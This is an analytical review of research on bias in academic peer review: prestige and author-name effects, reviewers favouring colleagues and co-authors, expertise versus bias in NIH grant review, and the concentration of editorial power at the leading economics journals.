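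These figures may be too high. Reviewers bid for papers, and those who saw names bid more often for papers from top universities and companies, so the two groups worked under slightly different conditions. The measure of quality is also noisy, since the scores two anonymous reviewers gave the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers on average, their papers will tend to be the better ones among those with the same noisy score, and even a reviewer who ignored names would favour them. Comparing how much each group of reviewers favoured famous authors would avoid this problem.

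All reviewers in the experiment received manuscripts without names, and the sighted reviewers saw the names only in the reviewing system, which may have weakened the effect. The experiment also ended before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it does not show how many acceptances changed.

Random disagreement between reviewers is a bigger problem for a notorious older study that Tomkins and colleagues describe, in which Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology papers to the same journals under invented names and institutions. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names for comparison, and reviewers often contradict each other. When a machine-learning conference sent some papers through two separate committees, the results implied that a second committee would accept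 only 38 to 64 per cent of the papers the first had chosen.

### Papers already in print

Readers can judge a published paper by its journal's reputation and, later, by the paper's citations. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, tested whether an author's status still matters at that stage. They studied life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation, appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. An appointment brings both prestige and a large research budget. To separate the effect of prestige from that of money, they looked at papers published before the appointment, which the new money could not improve.

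They paired each paper with one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not this appointment. The papers in each of the 3,636 pairs came from the same journal and year, had a similar number of authors, and had been cited at almost the same rate up to the appointment.

Overall, the appointment raised citations only slightly and briefly. The main exception was papers from the year before it, which gained about 24 extra citations over ten years, when control papers averaged 68 in total. That gain would move a typical paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. The boost was also larger for papers in less prestigious journals, on newer topics, or drawing on several fields, which suggests that readers rely more on status when they are unsure about the work.

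However, the matching is also weakest for the newest papers, since a paper a few months old has hardly any citation history to match. The foundation may have picked people whose latest work was about to attract many citations. If so, some of those 24 citations would have come anyway.

### Why the effects differ in size

The gap in status varied widely between studies. Huber and colleagues compared a Nobel laureate with someone almost unknown. In the WSDM study, authors counted as famous if they had at least 100 publications and three earlier papers at the conference. Azoulay and colleagues compared prize winners with other prize winners.

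In the Nobel experiment, Smith's name multiplied the odds of avoiding a "reject" by about 3.2 compared with no name. For a rough comparison, Tomkins and colleagues give a figure equivalent to 3.1 for an orthopaedics experiment in which 119 reviewers judged a made-up paper, some of them seeing the names of two past presidents of the surgeons' professional academy. Bigger names may have bigger effects, though the fields and outcomes differ too much to be sure. The evidence on institutions is less consistent. In an experiment with 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*, authors from the top and bottom institutions did about equally well whether or not referees saw their names, while those from middling ones did better when referees saw them.

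The outcomes also measure different things. A reviewer's recommendation is a judgement of one paper, and the WSDM scores are the same kind of judgement across many papers, including some too weak for a famous name to help. A citation may not be a judgement of quality, since someone may cite a paper only because the author's new appointment drew their attention to it. So a famous name could have a small effect on citations and a large one on reviewers.

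### Can luck make a superstar?

The philosopher Remco Heesen argues that a field could end up with superstars even if nobody was biased. In the model that Heesen (2016), in *Academic superstars*, describes, academics can tell roughly how much evidence a paper contains, prefer papers with more of it, and have limited time to read. Small differences in content then lead to large differences in readership. If papers report k kinds of experiment, with n repetitions of each, the expected readership is at least

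2^((n − 1)(k − 1))

times that of a paper with one repetition of each. With two kinds of experiment and five repetitions, that is 16 times as many readers. This requires a large community with papers at every combination of repetitions, but nobody in it looks at names.

The differences in content may come from skill or luck. Suppose that 1,000 scientists each run four experiments, and those who succeed at all four become stars. Fifty of them are good scientists, who succeed 80 per cent of the time, and the other 950 succeed 50 per cent of the time. We would expect about 20 of the good scientists and 59 of the others to become stars, so about three quarters of the stars would just be lucky. Heesen proves that if good scientists are rare enough, their share of the stars can be arbitrarily small. Researchers outside the specialty, who cannot judge the work themselves, then rely on the stars'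 names and widen the gap.

Michael Strevens, another philosopher, had defended the Matthew effect on the grounds that a star's name makes a paper more trustworthy. Heesen replies that the record behind the name may be due to luck. The name is still weak evidence of ability. In the example, good scientists are 5 per cent of the population and 26 per cent of the stars, but a star's next experiment has only a 58 per cent chance of success, compared with 51 per cent for everyone else. That difference would justify trusting stars a little more, but not giving them most of a field's attention and money.

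Heesen's model shows that superstars can arise without bias, but it does not show that bias is absent. The Nobel experiment is direct evidence that names influence reviewers even when they can read the whole paper. The citation results fit rational reliance on reputation better, since status mattered most where quality was hardest to judge, although prejudice might also have more influence there.

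Heesen also claims that nobody can find out whether superstars are mostly competent or mostly lucky, because the only measure of their work is the opinion of colleagues who already know their names. This seems too strong, since anonymous reviewers can judge a star's next paper without knowing whose it is. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, provide some such evidence from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference with double-blind review and public records. They ranked authors' institutions in ten tiers. Among papers with no public preprint to reveal the authors, ratings rose by 0.05 points per tier, or about 0.45 points from bottom to top on a scale of 0 to 10. We would not expect this pattern if success were pure luck, although better resources or reviewers' guesses about the authors could explain part of it.

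### When a track record is useful evidence

How much should a reviewer rely on a name? Suppose that each score equals the paper's true quality plus random error. The WSDM correlation of 0.38 then implies that only 38 per cent of the variation in scores reflects quality. A reviewer who wants to be accurate should therefore use roughly

estimate = 0.38 × own score + 0.62 × average quality of papers by similar authors

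If papers by famous authors are one point better on average, a lone reviewer should add about 0.6 points for a famous name. So a fairly large premium is not necessarily prejudice.

This defence works less well for a panel. The average of four independent scores is more reliable, at 4 × 0.38 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.38), or 0.71, so the name should add only about 0.3 points. But if all four reviewers have already added 0.6 for the name, their average still includes the full 0.6, twice what it should. It would be better for reviewers to score the paper without names and for one editor to consider the track record at the end.

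The defence also fails when past reviewers accepted someone's papers out of deference to their name, because a long publication list then partly measures that name. Reviewers may also treat a newcomer's missing record as a bad one. In *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions* (2019), Heesen and Romeijn prove that, under modest assumptions, even impartial editing puts less prominent research programmes at a disadvantage, for purely statistical reasons.

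*Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, found no clear sign that seeing names helps reviewers judge quality. Reviewers who saw names favoured papers with senior co-authors, but their ratings predicted eventual publication about as well as the ratings of reviewers who did not see them. Neither group's ratings predicted the quality of the talks. The reviews were noisy enough to hide a small benefit, but the comparison may also have favoured reviewers who saw names, because later publication may itself depend on names.

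### Does hiding the names work?

Anonymous review helps only if the names stay hidden. Tomkins and colleagues cite a study in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers 40 to 50 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. *Prestige over merit* (2025) also notes that reviewers often recognise senior authors. Preprints make it much easier to identify who wrote a paper.

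In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) examined ICLR papers whose scores were so close to the acceptance line that the area chair, who oversees the reviewers, had to decide. Among papers with the same scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution were 3.4 percentage points less likely to be accepted if a preprint had revealed the authors, but only 0.2 points less likely if not. Authors choose whether to post preprints, so this comparison is observational. A stricter statistical test could not distinguish the overall gap for 2019 to 2025 from chance, but it did distinguish the 2.8-point gap in 2026.

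Accepted papers by less prestigious authors later received fewer citations than those by more prestigious authors, the opposite of what we would expect if area chairs had held less prestigious authors to a higher standard. Area chairs may be using prestige as fairly accurate evidence of quality, or prestige may attract citations regardless of quality. Ibrahim and colleagues cannot tell which, and point out that double-blind review is meant to prevent chairs from using names in either case.

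Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in reviewers' scores at ICLR 2026. Ratings rose by 0.071 points per institutional tier when a preprint was available before review, compared with 0.050 otherwise. Across all ten tiers, the difference adds up to about 0.2 points, and it mattered most near the acceptance line. It may partly reflect better papers, since authors from more prestigious institutions were more likely to post preprints. A software fault also exposed authors' identities in November 2025, during the review period, so some papers may not have stayed anonymous.

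The same researchers also ran a controlled experiment with AI reviewers. Five models rated 600 papers, first with no author description and then with descriptions of authors at three levels of reputation. Four of the models gave the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points more when the author was described as a famous senior researcher than when the author was described as little known. Switching from human reviewers to AI would therefore not remove the problem, which matters because AI-assisted reviews are now common at large conferences. Leaving the author's name out of the prompt is easy, though a model may still recognise a paper it has seen in training.

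When one leading computer science conference adopted anonymous review, reviewers disagreed with each other more, and prestige bias fell less than the researchers had hoped, according to Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022). The extra disagreement may not be a loss, since reviewers who all defer to a famous name can agree and still be wrong. Anonymity is less effective when it is optional, because prestigious authors are less likely to choose it. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* found this pattern in 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals whose publisher encouraged anonymity. In a specialty of a few dozen people, reviewers can also often guess the author from the topic alone, so removing the name may achieve very little.

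## Do reviewers favour people they know, and does it make their decisions worse?

Reviewers do favour people they know, but a panel with ties to the applicants can still choose better than a panel of strangers. At a leading economics journal, editors and reviewers were more likely to approve papers by people they had studied or worked with. At the NIH, panels favoured applicants whose research was close to their own, but they were also better at telling which of those applicants were good, and the benefit of that expertise slightly outweighed the bias. The NIH evidence concerns people who work on similar problems, because the agency stops reviewers from judging their colleagues and co-authors.

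### Why the rejected papers matter

In a small specialty, a reviewer who guesses the author's name will often know the author too. But we cannot tell from counts of published papers whether editors favour their friends, because friends may also submit more. Suppose an editor accepts one paper in ten, whoever wrote it. Before she took the job, her former colleagues sent the journal 20 papers a year, and now they send 40 because they think she will like their work. She publishes four of their papers a year instead of two, without favouring them. She would also publish four if they still sent 20 and she accepted one in five, so we need to know how many of their papers she rejected to tell whether she favoured them.

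### One journal's files

*Clubs and Networks in Economics Reviewing* (Carrell, Figlio and Lusher, 2024) uses records of nearly 8,000 papers submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources* between 2007 and 2018. The journal publishes about 6 per cent of submissions. Its editors reject just over two thirds themselves (desk rejection) and send the rest to reviewers, who can see the authors' names. The team searched everyone's websites and CVs for ties, and built a co-author network from nearly 100 journals and four working paper series.

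Their comparison for reviewers is the stronger one. In simplified form, they estimated

chance of approval = effect of a tie + effect of the paper + effect of the reviewer

The second term covers everything about the paper that all its reviewers could see, including its quality. Suppose Anna and Ben review the same paper, and only Anna used to work with its author. If Anna approves it and Ben does not, the paper's quality cannot be the reason. Anna may just be more lenient, so the third term accounts for how each of them treats other papers. If she normally approves papers 10 percentage points more often than Ben, but 14 points more often when the author is her former colleague, the tie adds 4 points to her approval rate.

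Only one editor handles each paper, so this method does not work for desk rejections. The team instead compared papers that the same editor had handled, which removes differences between strict and lenient editors. They adjusted for the quality of the paper only indirectly, through the author's publications, university, doctoral programme and NBER affiliation. An editor may still see merits in a paper that its author's CV does not show. But when the team applied this cruder method to the reviewers, the results were much the same as before, so the adjustments probably account for most of the relevant differences between papers.

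The table shows how many percentage points each tie added to the chance of approval. For comparison, about 37 per cent of authors got past the editor's desk, and about 45 per cent of reviewers' recommendations were positive, meaning anything short of outright rejection.

| Tie to the author | Passing the editor's desk | Positive recommendation from a reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same doctoral programme | +5.2 | +6.2 |
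| Past or present colleagues | +4.6 | +3.7 |
| Same NBER programme | +12.2 | +2.3 |
| Direct co-authors | +26.5 | +9.6 |
| Share a co-author | +13.7 | −2.0 |
| Two or more direct ties | +8.9 | +6.7 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The effect of a shared doctoral programme on reviewers could plausibly be anything from zero to about 13 points, and the reviewer figures for NBER programmes and shared co-authors are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Editors also rarely handled papers by their own co-authors, so there is little data on those cases. But the general pattern is fairly secure, since people with several ties did clearly better at both stages.

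The NBER result is large and statistically robust, but it may not reflect friendship. NBER programmes group economists by subject, so an editor may be more interested in the questions that people in her own programme ask. The team adjusted for NBER membership, so membership itself does not explain the gap.

Ties to the editor still mattered after the reviews were in. Among papers with equally favourable reviews, belonging to the editor's NBER programme raised the chance of publication by a further 15 percentage points. Editors also did not discount praise from reviewers who knew the author. Carrell and colleagues found that a positive review raised the chance of acceptance by about 30 points, and by another 8 if the reviewer was the author's past or present colleague. A third of the papers the journal published had an author with a direct tie to the editor.

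### Did the favoured papers turn out worse?

Carrell and colleagues counted citations to the published papers to see whether editors were doing favours. Among papers that the same editor had accepted from authors with similar records, those by the editor's own co-authors received about 172 fewer citations than those by authors at least four steps away in the co-author network. Papers by people who shared a co-author with the editor received about 87 fewer.

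By contrast, papers whose authors had two or more ties to a reviewer received about 48 more citations, although this could be chance. Editors seem to have applied a lower standard to people close to them, while reviewers seem to have made some use of what they knew about the authors.

I put more weight on the editors' result. Well-connected authors probably get some citations from their friends, which would make their papers look better than they are, yet papers by authors close to the editor still did worse. Those extra citations could also explain the reviewers' result, even if the reviewers' judgement was no better. But very few accepted papers can have come from an editor's own co-authors, so I would not treat the editors' figure of 172 as precise.

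### Friends or schools of thought?

Reviewers may favour people they know for reasons other than friendship. Two economists who trained in the same department may have learned to trust the same methods and data, so each will find the other's papers convincing. Carrell and colleagues could not separate this from deliberate favouritism, but because the effects were strongest for marks of "club" or "elite" status, they suspect at least some of the bias is conscious.

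In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) studied reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*. The journal asks reviewers to judge only whether a study is scientifically valid, not whether it is important. Reviewers still favoured authors closer to them in the co-author network, by about 0.11 points per step on a scale from 1 to 4. Distant reviewers also gave higher scores than very distant ones, although neither would have had much to gain from favouring the author. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that scientists in different parts of the network disagree about what counts as valid work.

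This is plausible, but it fits the economics reviewers less well. They favoured their direct co-authors but showed no sign of favouring co-authors of co-authors. Perhaps reviewers for a single applied economics journal already agree about methods, so only personal ties affect their decisions. The neuroscience result may apply better to a field with rival schools, where removing an author's friends from the panel would not remove the author's intellectual allies or opponents.

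### How to separate bias from expertise

Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, tried to measure what reviewers know as well as whom they favour. Her 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, explains the method most fully, though its figures differ somewhat from the published ones. She used 93,558 applications for R01 grants from 1992 to 2005, both funded and rejected, and counted a reviewer as tied to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

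In her model, a reviewer recommends a stranger's application if its expected quality is above some threshold U. For an application in their own area, the threshold is U − B, where B is the reviewer's bias. If U is 60 and B is 10, the reviewer will recommend work in their own area that they expect to be worth only 55. The rest of the committee sees the recommendation but cannot tell whether the application is worth 55 or 90. It will still follow the reviewer's advice if the applications they recommend are worth more than 60 on average. If B is so large that the average falls below 60, the committee should ignore the reviewer's advice about their own area.

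Bias and expertise leave different traces in the funding decisions. Li estimated an equation that amounts to

chance of funding = a + b × tie + c × quality + d × (tie × quality)

Bias appears in b, because a biased reviewer helps applicants in her own area whether or not they are good. Expertise appears in d, because if reviewers know more about work close to their own, an application's quality should matter more when they have a tie to the applicant.

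This requires a measure of quality for rejected applications too. R01 applicants usually have to show substantial preliminary results, so they often publish the proposed work even if they get no money. Li searched for papers each applicant published on the proposed topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for much of the work, and counted their later citations. Funded and unfunded applications with the same review score had similar citation counts, so winning the grant does not seem to have distorted the measure.

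Another difficulty is that reviewers cite good scientists more often, so a tie is also a sign of quality. To get around this, Li used the fact that NIH committees have both permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary ones. The two kinds have similar publication records, but permanent members do much more of the initial reviewing and have more influence. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but happened to have been cited by different numbers of permanent members. These applicants looked about equally good, but some had ties to reviewers with more influence.

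### The size of each effect

Applicants had an average funding chance of 21.4 per cent, and each additional permanent member with a tie to the applicant raised that chance by 0.7 percentage points. Li attributes about 0.5 points of this to bias, as much as an applicant would gain from improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation. Committees were also more sensitive to quality when a permanent member knew the area. An application that would later earn 100 more citations then had a 1.09-point better chance of funding, compared with 0.67 points otherwise.

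When Li divided the applications into four groups by quality, ties to reviewers clearly helped only the best group. For weak applications, the reviewers' favour and their greater ability to spot faults seem to have roughly cancelled out.

She then worked out which applications the committees would have funded if they had treated applicants with ties to permanent members like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2 to 3 per cent fewer publications and citations. In the published paper, she concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, which seems about right for a difference this small.

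Some committees were far better than others at picking good applications, and ties could not explain the whole difference. At the median committee, an application one standard deviation better had a 6.3 per cent higher chance of funding. At the 75th percentile, the figure was 13.3 per cent. In the bottom quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to be funded. Ignoring ties would have lowered the median figure only from 6.3 to 4.7 per cent, so a funder might gain more by finding out which committees judge badly than by changing its rules on ties.

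The main weakness of using citations to judge reviewers' decisions is that they come from the same research community as the reviewers. If everyone in a specialty overrates a fashionable method, reviewers will fund it, their colleagues will cite it, and the reviewers will appear well informed. Li's comparison accounts for the popularity of individual applicants, but it cannot detect a mistake that a whole field shares.

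Reviewers can also be harsher on topics they know well. In a grant competition, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues assigned reviewers to proposals at random and hid the applicants' names. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) also raises the possibility that social networks subtly affect scores, because the seniority of reviewers and applicants seemed to change how expertise influenced scores. Knowing the subject may make reviewers stricter while knowing whose work it is makes them more generous, which would reconcile these findings with Li's result, but nobody has tested both in the same competition.

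### A biased panel that beats strangers

Suppose a funder has 48 grants for 100 applicants. A panel of insiders knows the work of 50 applicants and has never come across the other 50. Each group submitted 20 good projects and 30 weak ones.

A panel of strangers recognises 60 per cent of the good projects and mistakes 40 per cent of the weak ones for good. It therefore picks 12 good and 12 weak projects from each group, and 24 of its 48 grants go to good projects.

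The insiders judge unfamiliar applicants no better than the strangers do. Among the applicants they know, they recognise 18 of the 20 good projects and mistake only 3 weak projects for good ones. But they also knowingly fund 7 more weak projects from people they know. That leaves 20 grants for unfamiliar applicants, and half of those go to good projects.

| Panel | Grants to known applicants | Grants to unfamiliar applicants | Good projects funded |
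| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strangers | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Insiders who do favours | 28 | 20 | 28 |
| Insiders who do no favours | 21 | 27 | about 31 |

The insiders' knowledge helps them pick about seven more good projects than the strangers do, but their favours lose about three, so they still pick about four more. They could do as many as 15 favours before the strangers would match them.

But insiders are quite unfair to applicants they don't know. A good applicant they know has a 90 per cent chance of a grant, while an equally good applicant they don't know has a 50 per cent chance. A panel of strangers would have given both a 60 per cent chance. A funder that looked only at the quality of its grants would be happy with the insiders, even though a talented newcomer would have good reason to complain.

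### Should connected reviewers step aside?

The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding closely linked researchers, meaning those who cite the applicant's work, would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3 per cent. Throughout her study, the NIH already barred an applicant's co-authors, advisers, students and colleagues from discussing the application or voting on it. Her result is sometimes used to argue against strict conflict-of-interest rules, but it only estimates what a funder might lose by adding to those restrictions, not the effect of removing them.

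Carrell and colleagues studied the personal ties that the NIH bars, for which the evidence of useful inside knowledge is much weaker. Together, the two studies support excluding people with close personal ties and keeping those who only work on similar problems, which is roughly what the NIH does. The case for excluding people close to an author seems stronger for editors than for reviewers, given the citation results and editors' greater power over the outcome.

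Even so, recusal may not work if the other panel members know whose friend they are judging. The best-known example comes from a 1997 study of postdoctoral fellowships at the Swedish Medical Research Council, which found that applicants with a tie to a committee member scored higher than their publications could explain. The council did not let members score people they were tied to, so the higher scores must have come from the other members. The study was more famous for finding that women needed much stronger records than men to get the same score, and the council's board resigned soon afterwards.

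Sandström and Hällsten (2008), in *Persistent nepotism in peer-review*, repeated the analysis about ten years later. The gender gap had reversed, with men now at a disadvantage, but applicants with a tie still received a bonus of about 15 per cent. Sandström and Hällsten proposed that non-researchers lead the review process. In a reply in Läkartidningen, a Swedish medical journal, the research council objected that applicants with ties could score higher without any nepotism, and that recognised, well-established researchers should do the reviewing. The first objection is fair, since publications are a crude measure of merit. The connected applicants may have been better in other ways, though the objection doesn't show that they were.

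Editors could also keep connected reviewers but discount their recommendations, either by treating a strong one as lukewarm or by giving it less weight than the other reviews. But as Carrell and colleagues point out, the data show only the average bias. Some reviewers are scrupulous about their friends' papers and others are not, so a uniform discount would penalise honest reviewers and barely correct for the worst ones. Li told the American Economic Association that getting reviewers' information without their conflicts of interest is "a much harder problem" than excluding the reviewers.

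These citation counts also don't include any harm done when the expectation of bias discourages researchers. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li asks whether a researcher who expects the NIH to be biased against her field would put as much effort into her work or her application. She also told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority or a rural institution might look at a "clubby" field and decide not to enter it. If so, a study of applicants will understate the harm, because it leaves out people who never applied. Nobody has measured this effect, and it could easily be bigger or smaller than the 3 per cent that expertise seems to be worth.

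Recusal is also much harder in a small field. Suppose there are 30 specialists, each with a disqualifying tie to 12 of the others. If a paper has three authors and the ties are spread at random, each of the remaining 27 specialists has a (17/29)³, or about 20 per cent, chance of having no tie to any of them. That leaves five or six possible reviewers. The number would probably be somewhat higher because co-authors tend to know the same people. But the specialists without ties are likely to be the least familiar with the work, so the editor may have to choose between a reviewer with a tie to the authors and one unfamiliar with the topic.

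## How concentrated is control of the leading economics journals?

Control of the leading economics journals is highly concentrated. In 2011, more than half of the top five journals' board members had earned their doctorates at one of six American universities. It is less clear how much board members use their position to help others. According to the best-known estimate, an editor's colleagues publish about twice as much in the journal while that editor is in charge, but later work attributes most of the increase to papers by the board members themselves.

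### Why economics is so well documented

Economists broadly agree on which journals matter most, and those journals have a lot of influence over careers. In *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, Heckman and Moktan traced the job histories of tenure-track economists at the top 35 American departments. Papers in the top five journals strongly predicted who got tenure and how fast. Ability must explain some of this, since good economists both publish well and get promoted. But a substantial share of influential papers appear in other journals, so a department that relies on the top five will overlook some good work. It also leaves part of its tenure decisions to a few editors.

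The other reason is that the records are public. Journals print the names of their board members, whose CVs usually say where they trained and worked. Economists also circulate working papers before journals judge them, so Li could score papers' ideas independently of where they ended up. His results suggest it is useful to know who runs the top journals, because connections seem to matter most there. Connections accounted for 15 per cent of the variation his model could explain in whether a paper was published at all, and 39 per cent of the variation it could explain in whether a paper reached the top five.

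The main gap is that few economics journals disclose which editor handled a paper, so most researchers have to infer it from dates.

### Who sits on the boards

In an early count, Geoffrey Hodgson and Harry Rothman found that 71 per cent of the editors of 30 leading journals in 1995 worked at American institutions. Twelve universities employed 39 per cent of the editors, and nine universities had trained almost 60 per cent. Hodgson and Rothman worried that this concentration in a few institutions would leave too little room for new ideas.

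Ductor and Visser (2022), in *Concentration of power at the editorial boards of economics journals*, followed 106 economics and finance journals from 1990 to 2011, with 6,192 board members in all. They divided the journals into the top five, a second tier of 23 and a third tier of 78:

| | Top five | Second tier | Third tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board members with an American doctorate, 2011 | 79% | 80% | 63% |
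| Board members working in the US, 2011 | 65% | 71% | 52% |
| Average years in the same role, 1990–2011 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 6.9 |

At the top five journals, the share of board members working in the US fell by about five percentage points over the period, but the share with American doctorates rose from 74 to 79 per cent. Counting only employers would miss that rise, because a board member who works in London may have a doctorate from Harvard.

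Among board members of the top five journals, about 63 per cent served on two or more boards at once, compared with 23 per cent across the whole sample, and 29 per cent served on at least three. However, the extra posts mainly involved refereeing papers or preparing decisions for someone else. In 22 years, only one person had the final say over submissions at a top-five journal and another journal in the sample at the same time.

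People leave particular editorial roles fairly quickly, especially at the top, but many then move to another role or journal. Of those who first joined a board in 1991, 30 per cent were still on one in 2011. Between 1990 and 2010, the number of editorial posts at these journals rose by 56 per cent and the number of people publishing in them rose by 141 per cent, so the number of authors per post increased from about two to about three.

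To measure how far one institution dominates a board, Ductor and Visser borrowed the Herfindahl–Hirschman index from competition policy:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

where each s is the percentage of the board from one university. A board of ten people from ten universities scores 10 × 10², or 1,000. If five of the ten come from one university and the rest from five others, it scores 50² + 5 × 10², or 3,000. American regulators' 2010 guidelines treated a market above 2,500 as highly concentrated. By employer or by doctorate, 40 of the 106 journals passed that mark in at least one year, and 19 did so in at least 15 of the 22 years. The *Journal of Political Economy*, which is based at Chicago, passed it by employer every year. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, based at Harvard, never did, though it passed it by doctorate in ten of the years.

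This threshold is a rough guide at best, because small boards score high automatically. A board of three editors from three different universities is not a monopoly, but it would score 3,333.

The evidence on whether concentrated control does harm is mixed. Journals whose board members stayed one year longer on average had about 16 per cent less citation impact. Impact was also lower at journals where many board members had the same employer, but higher where many came from the same doctoral programmes. These are correlations across 106 journals, and the link with tenure may arise because successful journals find it easier to recruit new board members.

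Baccini and Re (2023), in *Who are the gatekeepers of economics?*, collected data on the 2019 editorial boards of 1,516 journals, with 44,460 members in 142 countries. They conclude that men at elite American universities still dominate the boards and that this seriously threatens innovative research. Their data support the first claim much better than the second, since a list of board members does not show which papers the boards rejected.

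Baccini (2026), in *A Stock-Flow Framework for Editorial Board Dynamics*, studied editorial boards as far back as 1866 and found that they became more stable and more closed between 2006 and 2019. He suggests that this may be a break with the past, when new journals kept creating new seats. His reading is plausible, but it rests on three snapshots, from 2006, 2012 and 2019.

### Who gets published

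Tommaso Colussi compared the academic histories of authors and editors at leading general-interest economics journals, and found that about 43 per cent of articles had an author with a tie to an editor. To judge whether ties helped authors get published, we would need to know what share of equally good papers had an author with such a tie. If that share were also 43 per cent, the ties would have made no difference.

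Authorship also seems to have become much more concentrated. Ricardo Dahis, an economist at Monash University, reports in a 2026 working paper that the top 1 per cent of authors received 38.4 per cent of the credit for top-five publications in 1990 and 78.3 per cent in 2025. The number of economists grew almost sixfold over the same period, according to his summary, which Marginal Revolution reproduces in *Persistent Inequality in Publishing in Economics*.

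The 1 per cent is presumably a share of the whole profession, or something close to it, in which case the group grows as the profession grows. It can hardly be a share of the people who publish in the top five journals each year, because that would be only a handful of economists, and they could not write three quarters of the articles.

Growth in the number of authors can by itself greatly increase the share of credit held by the top 1 per cent. Ductor and Visser counted 11,611 authors in economics journals in 1990 and 50,434 in 2010, so the top 1 per cent would have been 116 people and then 504. If the top five journals had published 600 authors in each of those years, and all 600 had received equal credit, the top 1 per cent would have held 19 per cent of the credit in 1990 and 84 per cent in 2010.

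Dahis's figures fit his description of a profession that "grows downward", with newcomers publishing in lower-tier journals while incumbents hold the top. They don't show that a shrinking group has captured the top five, but newcomers' chances of publishing there have fallen. Dahis found the same persistence within cohorts, subfields and each gender, so an ageing elite or one unusually closed specialty can't fully explain it. New journals reduced the concentration only slightly.

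Dahis explains the pattern with a model in which readers have too much to read, so they concentrate on established work. The model is close to Price's and Merton's accounts of how scientists cope with a growing literature, and it does not require editors to favour anyone. But he also found that the citation advantage of top authors' papers over comparable papers had narrowed. Top authors may now be filling more of the journals' space with weaker papers, or other authors may have caught up.

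Galofré-Vilà (2026), in *Network analysis of “top-five” economics journals*, examined every article published in the top five journals from 2000 to 2024 and found that theory had lost ground to empirical work, particularly in development, labour and public economics. This shift is some evidence against Hodgson and Rothman's fear that concentration would stifle change, though a field can change its topics and still exclude unfashionable approaches.

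Chen, Qiao and Zhang (2026), in *Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration*, found that collaboration between institutions declined through the twentieth century but has risen in the twenty-first. An editor's circle may therefore extend well beyond her own department, although the most influential study of editors' circles counted papers by department.

### Do an editor's colleagues publish more?

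Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons (2012), in *Networks and Productivity*, used turnover among journal editors to test whether editors help their colleagues publish. Harvard, for example, had an editor at *Econometrica* in 1969–77, 1989–92, 1996–99 and from 2009. If editors do help their colleagues, Harvard should publish more in *Econometrica* in those years than in others.

They made this comparison for every university across 30 economics and finance journals, with more than 50,000 articles going back to 1955. Because they couldn't see who had handled each paper, they assumed it was the editor from two years before publication. They also adjusted for three other explanations: the university was doing well that year, the journal was publishing more papers, or the university had always suited that journal.

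A university published about twice as much in a journal while one of its own people was the editor, and the increase mostly disappeared as soon as the editor's term ended. The analysis also included false appointments for the years just before and just after each editor's real term. Nearly all of the increase still fell within the real term, so a department's temporary enthusiasm for a subject such as game theory is an unlikely explanation.

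Brogaard and colleagues then asked whether the editors were doing their colleagues favours. Papers from the editor's university received about 10 to 20 per cent more citations than other papers in the same journal and year, and almost none of the difference came from authors citing themselves. The researchers concluded that editors know their colleagues' work well enough to spot good papers that a stranger would consider too risky.

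The count of the department's papers included the editor's own, but other economists took the result to mean that an editor's colleagues publish twice as much.

Ductor and Visser (2022), in *Network Effects or Rent Extraction?*, separated those papers from the rest. They used the same 106 journals as in their study of editorial power, and made similar adjustments. The table shows how many papers a department published per year in a given journal, on average, when it had nobody on the board, and how many it added when it did:

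| Authors | Nobody on the board | Extra with a board member | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board member alone | 0.023 | 0.023 | 100% |
| Board member with people elsewhere | 0.075 | 0.054 | 72% |
| Board member with colleagues | 0.038 | 0.039 | 103% |
| Colleagues without a board member | 0.394 | 0.043 | 11% |
| Total | 0.529 | 0.159 | 30% |

Board members wrote or co-wrote 0.116 of the 0.159 extra papers a year, or 73 per cent. Their colleagues wrote the other 0.043 without them, which is about one extra paper every 23 years.

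That comparison is a little unfair to the original study, because it includes board members who only referee or give advice. For editors with the final say, the colleagues' own papers rose by 0.086 a year, or 22 per cent, which is about one more paper every 12 years. Including papers written with the editor, the colleagues' total rose by about 36 per cent, which is still a real advantage but much smaller than a doubling.

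In a sample of 28 journals, almost the same ones Brogaard and colleagues used, even this remainder disappeared. Essentially all the extra papers had a board member as an author.

Ductor and Visser may have slightly overstated their case, for two reasons. Their data start in 1990, whereas the original study went back to 1955, so they could miss larger benefits to colleagues in earlier decades. They also classified anyone who served on a journal's board at any time in the sample as a board member throughout. If Anna edits a journal now and her colleague Ben served on its board ten years ago, Ben's papers count as a board member's, so any favour Anna does for him is left out of the colleagues' total. This could matter in departments such as Harvard's, where many people serve on boards.

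Board members' papers in the journal began to increase three or four years before they joined, jumped when they joined, and fell back when they left. The early rise suggests that publishing often in a journal helps people get onto its board. Their colleagues' papers did not increase for the first six years, then rose by close to 50 per cent. Since editors stayed for 5.4 years on average, most colleagues would never have seen the benefit.

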